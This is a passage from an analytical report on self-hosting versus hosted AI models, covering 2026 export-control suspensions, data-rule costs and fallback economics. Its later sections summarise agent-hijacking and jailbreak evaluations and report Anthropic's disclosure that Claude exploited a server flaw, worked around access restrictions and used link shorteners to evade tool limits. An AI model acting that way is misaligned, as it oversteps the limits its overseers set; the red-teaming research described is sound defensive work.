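Some rules exclude the contained model instead of the hosted one. In February 2025 the Australian government ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. Such bans mainly respond to the risk that an app will send data to China, which a downloaded model on an isolated server doesn't do.

The US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year instead restricts AI by developer. It directs the Department of Defense to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, High-Flyer, off its systems, and it restricts contractors' use of such AI in their work for the department. These restrictions apply even if the model runs on an isolated machine. Congress could go further, since the House chairmen's November report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work in general. An April 2025 White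 House memorandum on buying AI also directs federal agencies to favour American products, much as the European draft would favour European ones.

Because of these limits, American contractors give up more capability when they choose a model they can control. A contractor that has to keep its data in-house and can't use Chinese models is left with Amazon's Ergo or something weaker, and Ergo trails Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index by almost 50% more than Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Some contractors will decide that the loss is too great and pay for a hosted American model in an approved government cloud, so a rule against Chinese weights can reduce the number of organisations that hold any weights.

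### What data rules have cost firms

The best evidence on how data rules change firms' use of computing comes from the GDPR. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. They took the change among the European firms after the law came into force in May 2018 and subtracted the change among the American firms over the same period:

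effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

The subtraction removes trends that affected both groups, such as falling storage prices. European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. They therefore kept about 13 per cent less data for each unit of computing. Demirer and colleagues modelled how firms combine data and computing to produce information, and estimated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data.

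The GDPR also applies to personal data on a firm's own server, and most of its duties raise the cost of using that data wherever it is held, so the 20 per cent is not an extra cost specific to hosted models. Only the rules on transfers and outside processors affect hosted services more, and the study doesn't separate their effect from the rest. A single provider's records also don't distinguish data that a firm moves to its own machines from data it deletes. Some of the fall might therefore reflect a move towards containment rather than less use of data, depending on how well the study rules out such moves.

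Privacy rules can also change which vendors firms use. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, although they lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

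Both studies cover years before companies began using large language models, and a website can replace an advertising tool far more easily than a bank can replace a model. But the same incentive applies to AI, because a large vendor can spread the cost of audits, certificates and European data centres over many customers, while a small third-party host may be unable to afford them. A customer that can't run its own server may then have fewer hosts to choose from and end up using one of the large American companies whose dominance the rules aim to reduce.

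## What happens when a hosted model is withdrawn or changed

A customer of a large American vendor depends on the American government as well as on the vendor. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two strongest models, the government ordered it to restrict them, and customers everywhere lost access the same day.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend software against attack.

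On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The export control directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

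The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its own tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is correct, the order did little to limit attackers, because the government could not recall copies of Kimi already downloaded.

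Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns that such an order can cover indirect use. For example, if a company's sales software sends a foreign employee's request to Fable, that might count as an export. Companies therefore had to check their own tools for connections to the model.

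On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown. Customers using Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. In return, according to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases.

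Some websites announced the return much too early. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Fable had come back on 18 June with nationality checks, then published a correction on 22 June, when both models were still offline. corsummit (2026) also described a June restoration that never happened. Anthropic's status page showed the models as suspended throughout, so it was a better source for customers deciding when to reconnect their software.

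### What politicians said and what companies did

European politicians treated the shutdown as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug any infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the kill switch as no longer hypothetical. The European Commission, which had published its draft Cloud and AI Development Act nine days earlier, saw the shutdown as one more reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

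The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable and should secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. The threats would matter more than the contracts, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers, and only pressure on the American government could have changed the outcome.

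Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data analysis firm ChapsVision sounded calmer when they talked to Reuters the following week at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Marchandon (2026), in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, reports that all four companies already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. The article describes the restrictions as speeding this up but gives no example of a supplier that a company added because of them. Having many suppliers also doesn't guarantee a working fallback. Renault named DeepSeek among its suppliers but said it wasn't yet using it in a meaningful way.

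The contracts from those weeks are also weak evidence. On the eve of VivaTech, the French prime minister announced that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American company Palantir with ChapsVision, according to *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France’s Vivatech* (2026). Despite the timing, the suspension probably did not prompt this decision, because an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new data system in five days and Palantir had nothing to do with the suspension. ChapsVision also uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the agency may still depend on American models.

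Mistral, the leading European developer, announced partnerships with EDF, BMW and Airbus on 28 May, two weeks before the shutdown, but gave few financial details. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) complains that concrete contracts were sparse. NeuronFeed connects the company to growing demand for alternatives after the shutdown, but the growth it cites, from $20 million to over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, comes from figures Mistral disclosed in February. European customers clearly wanted Mistral before June, and none of this shows how much the shutdown increased that demand.

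### Usage before and after

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary on OpenRouter's traffic, argues that the suspension cost Anthropic part of its market and that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 took most of it. The weekly figures look like this:

| Week in June 2026 | All tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion |
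| 9–15, Fable released and withdrawn | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion |
| 16–22, GLM-5.2 released | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion |

The commentary measures Anthropic's loss from its peak, in the week Fable launched. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and its tokens rose by about 23 per cent.

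GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June at a much lower price than Anthropic's models, and would probably have won customers anyway. The daily figures support this explanation. An earlier version, GLM-5.1, was already available when Anthropic switched Fable off, so if the shutdown had sent many developers looking for a Chinese model, some should have moved to it. Instead, its use fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion in the three days before GLM-5.2 arrived. Two of those days were a weekend, but the Monday was also below average. The commentary's figure for GLM's rise, from zero to 6.7 per cent, seems to leave out GLM-5.1. With both versions included, GLM rose from roughly 2 per cent to 7.

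Customers on Vercel's gateway took to Fable quickly. In the four days it was available there, Fable received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Anthropic still took 61 per cent of the gateway's spending in June, down from 65 per cent in May but about the same as in April. Open-weight models nearly tripled their share of tokens between April and June, mostly because DeepSeek kept growing.

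Ramp's data on American businesses doesn't show them leaving Anthropic in large numbers either. The share paying the company rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, and it rose again in July and August. The share paying platforms that serve open models kept rising at about the same pace as it had since January. But the data doesn't cover the foreign companies with the most reason to worry.

Two other datasets show opposite trends in the use of more than one AI provider. Okta (2026), whose software manages employees' logins, found that the share of its customers using only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) used card payments and found that the share of software companies and startups paying for both OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 26.8 per cent in June to 15.4 per cent in July. Neither dataset is a good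 measure of how many organisations have a fallback. Okta counts Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so an organisation with Microsoft's office software and a Claude subscription already counts as using two. Slash's figures are volatile, with Anthropic's share of spending rising from 48 to 68 per cent in a month.

The suspension hurt Anthropic briefly. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that it slowed the company's revenue growth in June, but annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Analysts and investors told him that by August political uncertainty mattered less than price and performance. Anthropic's investors have a reason to say this because the company is about to go public. Fable sold slowly after its return, which fits their account but could also reflect fear of another shutdown.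 However, customers soon spent more on Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model from the same vendor under the same government, which favours their account.

The episode was a limited test of demand for control. Fable had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, so few organisations had built anything important on it, and it came back within three weeks. Buying and installing servers takes longer, so usage figures from the summer would not reflect most decisions to self-host. VentureBeat's later survey might have included some of those decisions, but few of its respondents were considering a cluster of their own. Customers' behaviour suggests that many wanted a second supplier or were content with an older Claude, and there is no sign of a rush to hold model weights themselves.

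### What a fallback is worth

This response was reasonable for most customers. The risk of losing access is part of *r*, the expected loss in the earlier inequality, and for each kind of interruption it comes to

expected loss per year = yearly chance of interruption × length in days × (daily value of the usual model − daily value of the best fallback)

The last term was small for most of Fable's customers because they could go back to Opus 4.8 on the same account, and many had been using it until that week.

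The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. A company gets $10,000 of value a day from a hosted model. Each year it has a 20 per cent chance of losing this model for 18 days and a 2 per cent chance of losing all hosted models for 60 days. A second vendor's model would provide 90 per cent of the value, and a self-hosted one 75 per cent.

| What fails | Fallback | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
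|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 18 days | None | $180,000 | $36,000 |
| One model, 18 days | Second vendor, ready at once | $18,000 | $3,600 |
| One model, 18 days | Second vendor, approved after 10 days | $108,000 | $21,600 |
| One model, 18 days | Self-hosted model | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| All hosted models, 60 days | None | $600,000 | $12,000 |
| All hosted models, 60 days | Self-hosted model | $150,000 | $3,000 |

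A second vendor that is ready at once saves the company $32,400 a year. Adding a self-hosted model saves only another $9,000 a year, all of it from the case in which every hosted model fails. A server like Saint-Luc's costs about $100,000 a year before staff. To justify that as insurance, the company would have to get about $111,000 of value a day from its models, and one server would have to be able to handle all the work.

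Using the self-hosted model every day would be far more expensive. The company would give up $2,500 a day, or $912,500 a year, to avoid interruptions with an expected cost of $48,000 even without a fallback. A hospital that only wants summaries of patients' files gives up almost nothing on an ordinary day by self-hosting and is also protected from interruptions.

The company can insure itself more cheaply than with an idle server by downloading an open-weight model, testing it on its own work and planning to rent processors when it needs them. In the example, this would be worth it if testing and upkeep cost $5,000 a year, as long as the company could rent the processors. It might not be able to, because every other customer of the hosted models would be looking for processors in the same week.

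### When all hosted suppliers fail together

Using two vendors gives good protection if their failures are unrelated. With interruptions as likely and as long as those in the example, both would be down at once for about 50 minutes a year on average. But American vendors answer to the same government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, while Fable was offline, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI's customers kept access to its existing models. However, Anthropic warned that the standard behind the order it received would halt essentially all new frontier releases if the government applied it to everyone.

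A third American vendor therefore gives a manufacturer in Munich little extra protection against this risk. Mistral or an open-weight model at a European host would add more, even if both were weaker. In Marchandon's article, Orange compares running a Chinese model on its own infrastructure to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The comparison is fair as far as custody goes, because no government can switch off the copy from abroad, although the organisation's own government can still forbid its use. But the copy also stays as it is, and self-hosting does not guarantee access to a newer model. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns in The Decoder that nobody should count on companies continuing to release open weights.

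A fallback also has to be usable in time. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check, before moving work to another model, whether their customer commitments, validation procedures, data restrictions or sector's regulations require a new review. In the table, a ten-day approval makes the loss six times as large, and the second vendor doesn't reduce the loss at all if approval takes longer than 18 days. A four-month review, the length of Duke's for Scout, would have finished in October if it had begun on 12 June, though replacing the model inside an approved tool might take less time than approving the whole tool.

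An organisation can prepare for a hosted model being withdrawn or changed by approving a second model in advance. EU banks already need a tested exit plan for critical services. A self-hosted model also needs approval, so it is better for this purpose only if the organisation can't get a second hosted model approved. That could happen to a ministry whose security rules allow only one vendor's service.

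### Retired models, changed behaviour and regional bans

Vendors routinely withdraw models, though governments rarely do. Vendors usually give notice, so a prepared customer pays to switch but has no downtime. Suppose, again for illustration, that moving to a new model and testing it costs $60,000. An organisation that has to move every year pays that amount annually, while one that keeps its own model for three years averages $20,000 a year. The $40,000 annual saving is more than four times what self-hosting saved in the example above. For a narrow task that needs expensive testing, routine retirement may therefore be a better reason to hold the weights than the risk of a repeat of June 2026. However, the organisation would have to keep using an ageing model, and it could get much of the same stability from a third-party host that promises to keep the version running.

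A model can also change while its name stays the same. A customer that tested Fable on 10 June and resumed work on 1 July was using a different product, because Fable had returned with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique over 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. These complaints are anecdotal, but Anthropic had itself predicted the effect on coding.

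A hosted model can change without its customers knowing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A person would ignore the marks, but a program that feeds the answer straight into another program would break. Customers can protect themselves by choosing a dated version and regularly running their own fixed set of tests, although the vendor can still change the filters around a dated version. When an organisation hosts the model itself, the model and its filters change only when its own staff change them.

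Regional bans can last much longer than the Fable suspension. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. For a Chinese firm, the leading American vendors are all unavailable all the time, so it has to use a domestic hosted model or hold its own copy of a model's weights.

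### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Access can also end because vendor and customer disagree about permitted uses. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The decision put a $200 million contract at risk, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports.

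Anthropic sued in two courts. One case went to a federal judge in San Francisco, and the other went to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Early rulings that spring were split. MeriTalk reported in April that, as a result, contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other work, and other federal agencies could keep using it.

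On 27 August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism and had no real grounds to think it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The department kept the supply chain risk label on Anthropic despite the ruling, according to *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (OECD, 2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the label, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision; one judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

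The Pentagon signed a deal with a second vendor, OpenAI, within hours, but Hegseth allowed six months for moving the work. Even a customer that can quickly sign a new supplier may therefore need to plan for a long interruption.

Contractors were in a worse position because their own customer had forbidden them to use Claude, even though it was still running. Holding a copy of the weights would not have helped them, since the ban covers Anthropic's products wherever they run. The Pentagon could have avoided the argument by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer could monitor its use or cut it off. That would have meant accepting a weaker model, and the Pentagon chose OpenAI's instead.

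## Whether holding the weights makes a model's behaviour easier to control

Running its own open-weight model would have freed the Pentagon from a vendor's terms, but it would not have guaranteed that the model behaved well. An organisation that holds the weights has some useful tools for controlling a model's behaviour, but it must do without the vendor's help.

### What custody adds and removes

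The simplest benefit of holding the weights is a model version that doesn't change. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) reports that one member of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, complained that unannounced API updates had broken their workflows.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model can also keep fuller records. It can store the *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes out before its answer, which leading vendors usually hide. It can also measure the model's internal activity. Its engineers might train an *activation probe*, a small program that recognises a pattern in this activity, such as one that tends to appear when the model is obeying a document instead of its user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave open whether traces or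 probes would reveal attacks that show no sign in the final answer. Few hospitals employ anyone who could build a probe, but a vendor can build one and run it for all its customers.

A customer can restrict an agent's network access almost as tightly with a hosted model as with a self-hosted one. The hosted model runs at the vendor, but the tools that open files, send email or run code can run on the customer's own machines. The customer can then block every connection from those machines except the one to the vendor. Self-hosting removes that connection too, which keeps the text private but does little more to limit what the agent can do.

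The organisation gains these tools but loses the vendor's monitoring. A vendor sees traffic from thousands of customers, so it can notice an attack that reaches each of them only once and close the attacker's account. It can also change its filters within weeks, as Anthropic did before Fable's return. An organisation with its own copy has to choose and update its own filters, fix flaws in the software that runs the model, and arrange out-of-hours support. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also download the weights and practise on them without being monitored.

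### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

*Agent hijacking* is prompt injection against a model that can take actions as well as write. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI gave the models tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the task material. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

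CAISI also tried a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Jailbreaks matter when an organisation doesn't trust its users, as with a public chatbot. An attacker can hijack a model even when every user is honest, because the attacker only has to get the model to read a document.

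The results apply directly to self-hosting because CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Bonn's hospital runs DeepSeek-R1, an earlier version of the model in the headline figures.

The comparison is limited evidence about open weights because it set Chinese developers against American ones, and one of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, put the technical test to political use by presenting it as proof that "American AI dominates". A ratio of 12 could also mean 6 per cent against 0.5, or 60 per cent against 5. A company might tolerate a rate of 6 per cent with some human checking, but probably not 60 per cent.

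### Newer open-weight models

By July 2026 the best open-weight model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks to deliver four malicious tasks through each kind of material. For every model, it found the most effective attack on one set of cases and then measured that attack on a new set, much as a real attacker would rehearse. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

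Developers can prepare for public attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new ones tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. CAISI ran the search five times per model but with only one malicious task and one kind of material, so this ranking is less certain than the result on public attacks.

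A public contest gives a broader comparison, though of older models. Dziemian and colleagues invited people to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. A successful attack had to make the model do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, also hide this from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

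Participants broke every model at least once. The best and worst results both came from hosted models: 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8 per cent. Kimi can't read images, so it wasn't tested on the tasks that involve operating a screen. Gemini did especially badly on those tasks, but it would have come last without them. Open-weight models were generally easier to break than Claude and GPT, which partly supports the headline of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But a customer who moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a self-hosted Kimi K2 would have gained both control of the weights and better resistance to hijacking.

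Small differences in these rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *a*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, hosted | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Kimi K2, open-weight | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hosted | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

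The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Successes in the contest rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, which gives the assumption some support. The success rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conditions, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A patient attacker would probably still succeed against even the best model in the contest, so an organisation that uses any of these models needs to limit what the agent can do.

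Network limits stop only some attacks. Suppose a company replaces Opus 4.5, running without restrictions, with a self-hosted Kimi K2 behind a firewall. Kimi's hijacking rate is 9.6 times as high, so the firewall has to make about 90 per cent of successful attacks harmless to restore the old level of risk. It might achieve that against the phishing and theft in CAISI's DeepSeek tests. It would not have stopped the assistant from marking the email as read, since that doesn't require data to leave the company's network. The company could also have put the Opus agent's tools behind the same firewall.

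A version of a model that doesn't change keeps its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, a relative of Saint-Luc's model that also reads images, and 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked 16 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest. Google's customers could get that improvement by testing the new model and switching to it. An organisation with its own copy of Qwen has to wait for better weights, then install and test them. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. Anyone can download these, including defenders who want to test their own filters.

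### Objections to the comparison

CAISI tested the American closed models with their vendors' filters switched on. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, because a self-hosted copy comes without them. The results are therefore relevant to a buyer who would install GLM and add nothing, but they don't show how the models would compare under equal protection. A competent security team might make GLM safer than the results suggest. Some of the vendors' filters target particular subjects, so filters may explain more of the difference in answers to dangerous questions than of the difference in hijacking. CAISI also notes that GLM might give different results through Z.ai's own service or a third-party host, since either could add filters.

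Rates from one test can't be compared with rates from another. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that planted instructions compromised an average of 19.6 per cent of runs across its models, against about 3 per cent of attempts in the contest. INFUSE used a prepared set of attacks, while the contest also counted every failed attempt by an amateur. A buyer should compare models only within a single test, preferably one that uses the buyer's own documents.

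Sponsors are another possible source of bias. Anthropic and OpenAI helped to design the contest, some of their staff are among the authors, and their models did best. The organisers reduced the risk by hiding the models' names from participants and presenting the models in a random order. CAISI also contributed to the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that robustness did not rise uniformly with capability. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same score on GPQA but very different hijacking rates. Within Anthropic's range the stronger models did resist better, so how a developer trains its models seems to matter most. A buyer can't infer a model's resistance to hijacking from its general test scores or from whether its weights are public.

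Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right choice less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation changed little, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. Laboratory tests may therefore exaggerate some kinds of misbehaviour, though this may not hold for planted instructions. An organisation that keeps full logs could make the same comparison for its own model if it has enough traffic to find comparable cases, but any one hospital has far less traffic to search than OpenAI.

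### How fine-tuning affects safeguards

A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can weaken those refusals. Some users do this deliberately. CAISI warns that people who self-host an open-weight model can get round its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks, and Lee and colleagues cite research on models altered so that they no longer refuse anything. An organisation can also weaken refusals by accident when it trains a model on harmless examples of its own work. But Lee and colleagues also cite fine-tuning methods that make models safer.

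A fine-tuned model therefore needs its own safety tests. Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen differ from the model Alibaba released, so a good result for the original is weak evidence that they are safe. An organisation that fine-tunes every few months has to pay for testing each time, which reduces the saving from keeping one model for years.

Refusing is also different from resisting hijacking. In the INFUSE tests, no model explicitly refused more than 1 per cent of the time, so a model that resisted an attack usually carried on with the user's task. A model might lose most of its refusals and still ignore planted instructions, but an organisation would have to check this before relying on it. If the model doesn't report an attack, staff may learn of it only by searching the logs.

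Strong refusals make a model less useful for some legitimate work. In tests, Beam, an American open-weight model released in November 2026, refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A customer who held the weights could try to train the model to comply with more harmless requests, but would risk also losing some of the justified refusals.

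### Unintended actions by hosted models

Hosted models misbehave too, even when their own developers are running them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of incident:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
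- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case". The model left the name and contact fields empty.

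Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal effect on the outside world and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier and studied in September. In one experiment, Anthropic altered the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It has a commercial interest in that judgment, but it released the transcript so that others could study it. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure two weeks before the October report. Its agents had interacted with several government websites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

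These cases are evidence against trusting hosted models too much, but also against the idea that holding a model's weights makes it behave well. Anthropic holds Claude's weights and can read full logs, retrain the model, study its internal activity and set its own network rules. It also has more specialists for this work than almost any customer, yet Claude still did things that nobody at Anthropic wanted. A hospital with a downloaded model has the same kinds of tools but far fewer people to use them.

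*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a form of containment. This is sensible when a developer can't quickly correct the behaviour itself, and a self-hosting organisation can easily do the same. But it works only for tasks that don't need the web, and the incident with link shorteners shows that a model may find gaps in a partial block.

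The disclosures may make hosted models look unfairly bad next to self-hosted ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI looked for incidents and published them. If a self-hosted Qwen agent filled in the wrong form on a government website, the company running it might not notice and would seldom have a reason to tell anyone. The lack of similar reports about self-hosted models is therefore not evidence that they behave better.

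### Why a weaker model can be safer or less safe

A weaker model is more likely to make mistakes, but it may be less able to do serious damage. The expected harm per task is the chance of a harmful failure multiplied by the average harm when one occurs. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Model | Chance of harmful failure | Average harm | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with access to a company network | Stronger | 0.5% | $4,000 | $20.00 |
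| Agent with access to a company network | Weaker | 2% | $500 | $10.00 |
| Summary of a patient's file | Stronger | 0.5% | $500 | $2.50 |
| Summary of a patient's file | Weaker | 2% | $500 | $10.00 |

The weaker model is safer on the network because doing serious harm there takes skill, and it may start on something dangerous but fail to finish. Leaving an allergy out of a summary takes no skill, so the weaker model's limits don't make it safer in that task, and its unreliability makes it four times as dangerous.

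The gap in dangerous skills between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models was large in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, the strongest models achieved full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi in none. A hijacked agent inside a company would usually get less far if it ran on Kimi than if it ran on one of the stronger models.

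That protection is partial and doesn't last. Kimi completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, had reached only step 11 on average. An organisation that keeps upgrading to the best open-weight model soon loses the safety that came from its model's weakness. Many harmful actions, such as forwarding a password or deleting a folder, also need little skill. And the protection disappears if the organisation gives a contained agent more freedom because the agent seems safe.

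In safety terms, a weak model is best suited to work where failures are easy to spot and only a skilled attacker could exploit the agent's access. It is poorly suited to writing summaries of medical files that nobody checks, even though contained models come closest to hosted ones in general capability on such tasks. A contained model with a 98 per cent success rate would fail four times as often as a hosted model with a 99.5 per cent rate, although the two would seem almost equally good.

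### Buyers who want fewer restrictions

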